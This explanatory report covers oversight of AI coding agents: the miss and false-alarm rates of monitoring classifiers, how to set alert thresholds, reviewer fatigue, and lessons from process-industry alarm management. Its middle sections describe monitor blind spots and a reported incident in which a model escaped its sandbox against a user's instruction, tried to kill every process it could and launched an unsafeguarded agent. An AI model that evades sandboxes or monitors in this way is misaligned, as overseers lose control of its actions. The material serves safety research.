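Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The harmless ones were real tool calls by its employees. The 52 overeager actions were also real, and came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The last set consisted of artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
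|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and more than doubles the misses. Calculated from the first two columns, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the reasoning makes the classifier better at separating dangerous actions from harmless ones. The threshold, measured by the criterion c, also rises, from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the full system needs more evidence before it blocks anything.

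The false alarm rate is fairly precise for Anthropic's own staff, but 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. A rate of 17% is about 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% equals 3.4 cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses, and the main uncertainty is how much it increases them.

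The results probably look better than they should because the only overeager actions in Anthropic's sample were ones that someone had noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases, so that stage may do worse on new ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it detected that the agent was about to overwrite shared history, but treated "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as permission to do so. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. If these misses all came from the sample of 52, "most" could mean as few as five cases. Still, the finding fits the results of Jing and colleagues, whose content-safety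 model failed when only the permission changed. Improving a classifier's ability to identify dangerous commands would not fix such errors.

An independent test suggests that unclear requests are a serious weakness of auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. This was partly because the exemption for project files let 36.8% of the 253 actions skip the classifier. For example, when a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

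The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. The researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose, and they don't regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real users write such requests, which the test did not measure.

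### What Anthropic has changed since

Auto mode now affects many more people because it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). The basic sequence is the same, but Anthropic has moved the classifier to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier now also reads the project's file of standing instructions and checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether any exists.

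Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the system with artificial examples. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%, because the Apollo attacks were deliberately malicious, unlike the 52 real cases.

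Users can also close a gap in the first step, where an allow-rule for a harmless command may still let through a dangerous option that the rule's author did not think of. They can now turn on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of their allow-rules, but the check delays each command.

The hand-over to a person has become weaker for agents that run unattended. The limits are still three and twenty, and users can't change them. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. Now Claude keeps working, though the refused action doesn't run. An agent on an overnight job could be refused twenty times before anyone looks. A company that wants an alert has to set one up, for instance by attaching a small program that runs whenever the classifier refuses an action.

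### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI's Auto-review also judges one action at a time, and only when Codex asks to go beyond its restricted environment, or sandbox. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The sandbox reduces the number of actions that need review, but harm inside it goes unreviewed. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happened within the workspace and would never have triggered a review.

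Judging actions one at a time became less adequate when OpenAI began using a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model ran a public benchmark and was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to make one. Submitting code to GitHub is routine, but here it broke the instruction the user had given at the start. The hour of failed attempts to get out was also a warning sign, which could be detected only by looking at many commands together.

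After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and may let the work continue. Unlike the alert in the payments example, the pause stops the agent while the user investigates, but a false alarm also stops the work until someone responds.

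Reading the whole sequence allows a monitor to connect an early instruction with a later action, or to detect when several permitted steps add up to something nobody approved. It can also take a lot of computation. If a task has 200 steps and each adds 500 words to the record, a monitor that rereads everything after each step reads about 10 million words, while one that reads each step once reads only 100,000. Rereading after every twentieth step reduces the total to 550,000 words, but an alert may then come up to 19 steps late.

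A longer record may also make the judgement harder, as Anthropic found when it showed its classifier the agent's messages and the tool results. Claude Code shortens old parts of a conversation when it gets too long, and Anthropic warns that this can remove a user's instruction such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it stops enforcing the instruction once that message is gone.

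To test its monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts or false alarm rate.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, it started a second coding agent with the safeguards turned off, which Anthropic's default rules specifically block. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, although this finding depends partly on the monitor's ability to detect circumvention.

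### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also stop and ask a person without being prompted. This needs no separate monitor, and the agent has information that a monitor may lack, such as the contents of the files it has read and the alternatives it considered. Asking takes little besides the user's time. But, as with Operator's confirmations, an agent that doesn't recognise a danger has no reason to ask.

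Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well agents judge their own work. They tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of each command's changes and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper, which had a separate model judge the effects before keeping them.

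As agents improve, they can become less likely to stop and ask the user. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of the sandbox, so users learned of the problem without a monitor. The newer model often kept trying. Product design can have the same effect. For example, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them.

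## Where should the threshold be set?

Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The number of false alarms for each real danger depends mostly on how rare dangerous actions are. Axelsson (2000) made this point about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

### From error rates to precision

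Axelsson starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Only 1% of healthy people test positive, but there are so many healthy people that these false positives far outnumber the sick. People tend to guess a much higher chance because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

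The same calculation gives a monitor's precision. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. True alerts make up b × (1 − m) of all events, and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f, so:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. These counts are hypothetical, but Anthropic measured the error rates below for auto mode's classifier.

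| | Both stages | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 6.6% |
| True alerts a day | about 8 | about 9 |
| False alarms a day | about 400 | about 8,500 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.1% |
| Review time at three minutes an alert | about 20 hours | about 425 hours |

The two error rates in each column come from different samples, so they might not both apply to the same traffic. The example also sends every flag to a person, which auto mode doesn't do. The table therefore describes a company that uses a similar classifier to raise alerts, and doesn't show how often Claude Code interrupts its users.

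Catching all 10 dangerous actions would raise the two-stage classifier's precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of its alerts to be true, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of its current level.

Axelsson found the same pattern with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions did slightly worse, with 58% of its alerts true. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts were true even with perfect detection. He expected security officers to lose faith in a system long before that, probably by the time half its alerts were false. He based this on studies of people running power stations, mills and ships, and acknowledged that nobody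 had tested it in computer security.

An alert with 2% precision still carries a lot of information, because it raises the probability that an action is dangerous from one in 10,000 to one in 50. The absence of an alert is much less informative. In the example, 99.998% of the actions that the two-stage classifier doesn't flag are harmless, compared with 99.99% of all actions.

### Why precision in a test is misleading

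Researchers who test monitors have to include a much higher proportion of dangerous cases than a company would normally encounter. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a set of about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In the part on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, 1,881 of the 2,828 transcripts are harmful. If a monitor caught 90% of those and flagged 10% of the rest, about 95% of the transcripts it flagged would be harmful. If only one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, that figure would fall below 0.1% for the same monitor.

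Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on the base rate. They let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, then compare how many harmful ones each catches. They argue that companies choose thresholds in a similar way, starting from the number of false alarms their reviewers can handle.

A reported false alarm rate also depends on what the researchers counted. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent repeatedly press another to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. Raghav used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict each leak before the agent wrote it. The threshold was set so that the probe flagged 5% of calls to the model in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. In new episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its alerts were real. About one call in 48 was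 a leak. Leaks would be rarer in ordinary work, so a far smaller share of alerts would be real.

The probe flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout. But these episodes had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them had at least one flag. That may be acceptable if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag stops the agent, it would interrupt more than half of the episodes in which the agent did nothing wrong. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, which flagged about one in twenty of these episodes but caught only 26% of the leaking episodes in time.

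### When is an alert worth sending?

Precision describes what an overseer will receive, but a company also has to weigh the harm an alert might prevent against the cost of reading it. Let p be the chance that the action is dangerous, r the chance that the overseer catches it if it is, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of the review. If the company sends no alert, its expected loss is p × L. If it sends one, it pays c and still suffers the loss when the overseer fails to catch a dangerous action, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. The alert is the cheaper option when:

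p × r × L > c

The lowest chance of danger that justifies an alert is therefore c / (r × L). If the loss is 50 times the cost of a review, that cut-off is 2% for an overseer who catches everything. It is about 15% for one who catches 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. That catch rate may not apply to alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing an AI's suggestions also hold when people review its autonomous actions.

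A less reliable overseer should get fewer alerts, even though she misses more dangerous actions. Each of her reviews takes as much work as a more reliable overseer's but prevents less harm, so only the more suspicious actions justify one. For the rest, the company has to consider other responses, such as blocking the action automatically.

The cut-off also depends heavily on the size of the loss. In this table, a review costs 1:

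| Loss | Overseer catches 100% | Overseer catches 75% | Overseer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | Never worth an alert |
| 50 | 2% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 136,000 |

The last row matches the customer database from earlier, where a $3 check might prevent a $3 million loss. Deleting it warrants an alert even if the overseer usually misses the danger. In the first row, a review by the weakest overseer would prevent a loss of only 0.68 on average, even if the action were certainly dangerous. A company that uses one threshold for every trigger will therefore send too many alerts about small losses, too few about large ones, or both.

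The chance of catching a danger, r, depends partly on whether the alert comes in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that agents can keep working, and cause more harm, until a person responds to a correct alert. A monitor with a lower threshold tends to raise its first alert sooner. In one of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. They give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between those two points. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent. In the prompt injection transcripts, the typical window for a timely flag was only two messages long.

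### Judge the last alert, not the average

The rule applies to each alert separately, so a company considering a lower threshold should look only at the alerts this would add. Suppose it replaced the two-stage classifier with the first stage alone. Precision across all alerts would be 0.1%, or about one true alert in 900, but only one of the 8,100 added alerts would be true. Reading the added alerts would take 405 hours. With a perfect overseer, this would be worthwhile only if the loss were about 7,800 times the cost of a review.

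An average can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that 40 of the two-stage classifier's 408 alerts have high scores and include 7 of the dangerous actions, while the other 368 include 1.3 on average. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all alerts within a group are equally suspicious.

| | Alerts | Chance that each is dangerous | Perfect overseer (cut-off 2%) | Overseer who catches 13.6% (cut-off 15%) |
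|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 40 | 17.5% | Send | Send |
| Low scores | 368 | 0.4% | Don't send | Don't send |
| All alerts | 408 | 2.03% | Average suggests sending all | Average suggests sending none |

If the 408 alerts are judged by their average, a perfect overseer should read all of them, but 368 aren't worth her time. The weaker overseer would get none, although the 40 with high scores are worth sending even to her.

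A company can also wait for more evidence on alerts near the cut-off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes detection useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting time. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flagged an action, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, the chance that the action was dangerous would rise from 2% to about 81%. But real mistakes are often related. Raghav found that false alarms clustered in the same episodes, so a second flag in an episode would add less evidence than in this calculation. Waiting also gives the agent time to finish a dangerous action before anyone intervenes.

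### When the number of reviewers is fixed

So far the rule assumes that the company can pay for another three minutes of review whenever an alert justifies it. In practice, it has a limited number of people on duty. An engineer who reads alerts for six hours a day can review 120 of them. The company would need four engineers for the two-stage classifier's alerts and 71 for those of the first stage alone.

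If the company has only one engineer, it should rank the alerts by p × r × L and send her the top 120. Suppose the 120th alert is worth 3 and reviewing an alert costs 1. The cut-off then rises from 1 to 3, and the company skips some alerts that would be worth reading if it had more people. The gap between the two cut-offs also helps it decide whether to hire someone.

If all the alerts involve similar losses, the company can set such a threshold without knowing the base rate. Almost all of its traffic is harmless, so it can set the threshold at the score that only 0.12% of a normal day's actions exceed. It should use data that wasn't used to train the monitor. When Raghav used the training episodes to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of refusing episodes, the probe flagged 29% of refusing episodes in the test.

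Some monitors cannot reach the required false alarm rate at any threshold. Pramod and colleagues built one that gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts on one set of tests, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would have flagged those too.

A threshold that works on an average day may also fail when agent activity surges. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a surge could trigger many flags at once and overwhelm reviewers. Raising the threshold during a surge would keep the queue short, but a surge may be a sign that something has gone wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load by risk level and time period. If alerts exceed the cap, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This reduces the agents' output, but nobody has to ignore alerts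 that would normally deserve a review.

The company must also decide who gets each alert. Researchers on "learning to defer" study when software should pass a decision to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates how likely each person is to judge a case correctly, and another estimates how likely the software is to be right. An optimiser then assigns all the cases to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Without those limits, the best analyst might get every case. In tests on fraud detection, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the nine analysts were simulated and the simulation didn't include fatigue.

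### If attention falls as alerts pile up

If overseers do tire, each alert they read also makes them less likely to catch later dangerous actions. Suppose one more alert lowers an engineer's chance of catching the next dangerous action by two percentage points. If missing that action would cause a loss of 50, the extra alert adds an expected loss of 1, equal to the cost of the review itself.

Turan simulated this effect with the same 125 agent actions he used to test agreement between raters. He labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The 125 actions included 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100.

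In his scheme, letting through an action that should have been blocked costs 50, letting through one that needed approval costs 5, and an unnecessary review costs 1. If reviewers never made mistakes, the cheapest policy was to send them almost everything. Turan then made the reviewer's reliability depend on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 she reviews. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review. It is 60% at the 45th and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan tried three capacities:

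| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending the reviewer everything increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. However, Turan assumed the decline in attention and did not measure it. He also calls the formula optimistic because it treats a fresh reviewer as error-free.

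The percentages in the table aren't targets for a company to copy, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking. A reviewer who received 64% of those actions would see many real dangers. In the example with 100,000 actions a day, sending 64% would mean 64,000 alerts.

In that example, whether the stricter threshold helps an engineer catch more dangerous actions depends on his formula's assumption that she misses more of them as she reads more alerts. Under the formula, one engineer with a capacity of 50 who received all 408 alerts in random order would catch about 34% of the dangerous actions, or roughly 3 of the 8. If she received only the 40 alerts with high scores, she would catch all 7 of the dangerous actions among them. If she instead caught 75% of dangerous actions no matter how many alerts she had read, the stricter threshold would still save about 18 hours of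 work, but she would catch about 5 dangerous actions rather than the 6 she would catch by reading everything.

The order of the alerts also matters. Under Turan's formula, an extra alert does harm only by pushing later ones further down the queue. If the engineer read the most suspicious alerts first, adding weak ones at the end would not make her miss the earlier ones. That works for a daily review, but she has to read urgent alerts as they arrive, which leaves her open to deliberate overloading if her attention does decline.

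A company can't set its cut-off at a 15% chance of danger until it decides whose definition of danger to use. Two managers who argue about the threshold may be disagreeing about whether installing an unfamiliar package is dangerous. Turan's simulated raters agreed only moderately (0.52). The cautious and compliance-focused raters agreed fairly well (0.71), but the cautious and pragmatic raters reached only 0.42. The majority view matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

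Turan's idea of a reviewer who gets tired comes from FALCON, a method that changes which cases it sends to a person as their workload grows. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume that people improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% early in the session and later falls towards 70%. FALCON counts the cases it has sent and learns when a person's help is worth some of their remaining attention. It may send a hard case to someone who is fresh but leave a similar one to the software late in the session.

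FALCON was more accurate than the other methods on four collections of images, whatever share of the work went to people. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the people with the same kind of fatigue curve they used to train FALCON. Their results show that software can make good use of a fatigue curve whose shape is roughly right, but they don't establish what shape the curve has for people overseeing agents.

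*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 real reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload, but reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine. Because the study measured experience over many reviews, it can't show how many alerts a person can read in one day before their attention drops. Anthropic's experiment is closer to that question because its testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they were answering approval prompts rather than reading alerts.

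A company could measure the decline among its own overseers by planting known dangerous actions among the alerts and comparing the share they catch early in a shift with the share they catch late. To reliably detect a drop from 75% to 50%, it would need roughly 60 planted actions at each end of the shift. In the example, real dangerous actions would take about two weeks to produce that many true alerts, and nobody would know about the ones the overseers had missed.

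## Who decides what is on the list, and who may change it?

Engineers who receive too many alerts and users whose agents keep stopping will want to remove some triggers, while people whose data an agent has leaked will want to add some. Refineries, chemical works and power stations have had written guidance on settling such requests since the late 1990s. This guidance is the most developed model available, and it was written in response to accidents in which alarms gave operators little help.

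### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the unit that broke heavy oil into lighter fuels. A valve in that unit was shut, although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not drain. The excess escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned waste gas. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

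*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes besides the valve. Maintenance was inadequate, somebody had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control room screens gave no overview of the process, and there were so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively.

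In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms' priorities did not help them choose which to handle first. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as "high" priority, even though many were only informative, and the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

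HSE's inquiry recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also said the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. For an AI agent, this would mean automatically blocking the worst actions, even if the alerts are good.

HSE then paid for a survey of the chemical and power industries. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) concluded that alarm system performance was very important to plant safety. Human Factors 101 reports that the full study, which HSE published in 1998, found the Texaco problems widespread and preventable.

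That September, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, says operators there routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and during one incident they received 8,500, at about 12 a minute.

### From a guide to an international standard

The survey led to a guide, *EEMUA 191*, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999. EEMUA says that users of alarm systems developed it with input from HSE. The International Society of Automation, a US-based professional body, followed with a standard, ISA-18.2. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted this into a worldwide standard, IEC 62682, in 2014. The current versions include IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and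 EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Companies that run plants therefore had a large part in writing the rules, but they aren't the only ones who judge whether a plant's alarms are good enough. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the EEMUA guide among its related documents, so a company that ignores the guide at a British plant may have to explain why to an inspector.

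### The life of an alarm

All three documents treat an alarm as something a plant must justify, maintain and sometimes remove. The life cycle starts with a written alarm philosophy, which defines what counts as an alarm, who is responsible for what, how to set priorities and how to measure performance. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a centre within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, says that without a philosophy, names and priorities tend to become inconsistent as the plant grows, and a single fault tends to set off several alarms of similar priority, for the cause and for each of its effects.

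The next step is to identify where an alarm may be needed. In a new plant, proposals for alarms come from design reviews and hazard studies. An existing plant already has an alarm database, but the IChemE Safety Centre notes that it is often unclear why a given alarm exists.

The next step is rationalisation, in which a team examines each proposed or existing alarm and records the reasons for it. The team includes experts from several disciplines and a facilitator, and it should consult the operators. For each alarm, it needs to establish the cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the response required from the operator, and the time available to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for operators to have time to carry out their defined response before the situation escalates. An event that requires no response shouldn't be an alarm, though the plant can still record it.

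The retailer could put the purchasing agent's events through the same test:

| Cause | Consequence if nobody acts | Response | Time available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details | The next payment may go to a fraudster | Phone the supplier on a number already on file | Until 6 p.m. | Alert, high priority |
| The agent places six orders of $4,500 with one supplier | The retailer may pay $27,000 for stock it doesn't want | Ask the buyer, and cancel if necessary | Until the next morning | Alert, medium priority |
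| The agent reads 300 web pages in an hour | None from the reading itself | None | None needed | Log only |

Filling in the response column is the most useful part of the exercise. If nobody at the retailer can say what the engineer should do about an alert, she probably won't know either when it arrives at 5:50. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also says that operators must believe every alarm is valid and needs a response if they are to respond dependably.

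Rationalisation also sets each alarm's priority. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. A much larger share of high-priority alarms means that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly. At Milford Haven, most alarms had the same priority, so the system could hardly help operators decide which to look at first.

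Once the alarm is in use, an operator may need to silence it, for instance when a faulty sensor keeps setting it off. The standards allow this through "shelving", in which the operator hides the alarm temporarily and a control such as a time limit brings it back. IEC deals separately with alarms that a plant takes out of service and with alarms that software suppresses by design, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is switched off. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to track shelved alarms, because a long list suggests operators no longer find the system useful.

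A permanent change has to go through a procedure called management of change, in which somebody other than the operator reviews and approves it. The team can estimate the effect beforehand by checking which alarms from the past month or year would have sounded under the new settings. A company with good logs could do the same for agents by running last month's tool calls through a revised trigger list. For a large redesign, the IChemE Safety Centre also calls for a formal hazard analysis.

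Monitoring and audits continue for as long as the plant runs, because an unmanaged alarm system deteriorates over time. Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant usually start with its "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If fixing those isn't enough, or if the alarm priorities are badly wrong, the plant needs a full review.

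Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, examined published evidence on strategies for reducing alarms. They concluded that these strategies had been less successful than expected, apparently because they took information away from operators. This is a reason to keep a rejected alarm's data where an operator can look it up, as the retailer would with its count of web pages.

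### How many alarms can one operator handle?

The guidance also sets limits on the alarm load. The IChemE Safety Centre collects the main ones:

| Measure for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes in normal operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
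| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

The target for normal operation assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. That estimate does not show how many alarms a person can take in before their attention suffers.

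The target for emergencies has more research behind it, though most of it came after EEMUA published the number. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe an earlier analysis of video recordings of operators training on a simulator, who took about 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm. Other research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. That allows about 61 seconds per alarm (49 / 0.8), so an operator can handle about ten alarms in ten minutes.

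An industry consortium later commissioned Louisiana State University to test operators' limits. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments. In the first, students ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at twenty. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest.

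These results suggest that the targets are conservative, but the participants only had to answer alarms. Real operators also run the process, talk to colleagues and fill in records. An hour in a laboratory also can't show what happens after months of mostly unimportant alarms.

Plants have found the alarm target for normal operation achievable but the target for emergencies very hard to meet. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged between one and two. Only two came close to staying under ten at the worst moments, and those two may not have had a serious upset. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to abandon the alarm system.

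The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about 5 in HSE's earlier survey, but the companies had mostly supplied data from their better consoles. Even 2.3 per ten minutes is about 330 a day, within the range that operators at the Australian gas plant had learned to ignore.

Some participating companies complained that the targets ignore context, such as a unit's size or level of automation. Reising and Montgomery found that no single feature of a console strongly predicted its alarm rate and concluded that there was no "silver bullet". None of these studies compared accident rates between plants that met the targets and plants that didn't.

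The figures are therefore a rough guide at best for people who oversee agents. An engineer who reads 120 alerts in a six-hour day handles 3.3 every ten minutes, which is poor by the plant standard. But reading alerts is her whole job, and she doesn't have to watch a pressure gauge return to normal after each one. If she also had to write software, the plant target of about one every ten minutes might be more realistic. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust the numbers to their own situation.

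### Lists that public bodies keep

In a plant, the company still writes its own list. For some events, public bodies have taken that decision away from the companies involved.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are inherently serious conditions often caused by medicines, such as acute liver failure. It released the list in August 2016 (Mezher, 2016, *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring*). Regulators receive far more reports of suspected side effects than they can study closely, so they use statistics to decide which to review first. Events on the list get special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria" (EMA, *Signal management*).

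A statistical test checks whether there are more reports than expected by chance. With a new medicine and a very rare condition, there may be only one or two reports, which is too few to show a pattern, and more patients would be harmed before enough reports arrived. The list includes only events rare enough to examine individually. This avoids the base-rate problem, since most reports of conditions common in the general population would be unrelated to the medicine.

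Listing an event doesn't establish that a medicine caused it. EMA's expert committee, PRAC, assesses safety signals and may recommend anything from no action to urgent restrictions. EMA describes the list as a safety net rather than a complete set of terms to search for. It reviews the list in light of experience but doesn't say who may propose an entry or what evidence they would need.

The European Union sets its list of reportable aviation occurrences by law. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety. The European Commission lists these occurrences in a separate regulation, 2015/1018. They include loss of control in flight and runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. Changing the list requires a formal legal act on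 which a committee of member states votes.

A controller who sees a runway incursion doesn't have to decide whether it was unusual or part of a trend before reporting it. If staff reported only incidents they thought significant, analysts could easily miss a weakness that produced one minor incident at each of ten airports. An airline also can't remove an event from the list because the reports are inconvenient or make it look bad.

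Reports from both lists go to analysts who have days or weeks to study them, so the lists can include events that need no immediate response. A company copying this approach for agents should send many such events to a daily review instead of to the engineer on duty.

### Three layers of authority over an agent

No public body keeps a comparable list for AI agents. Instead, the vendor that makes an agent, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it each decide part of what it may do without asking, as is the case with Claude Code.

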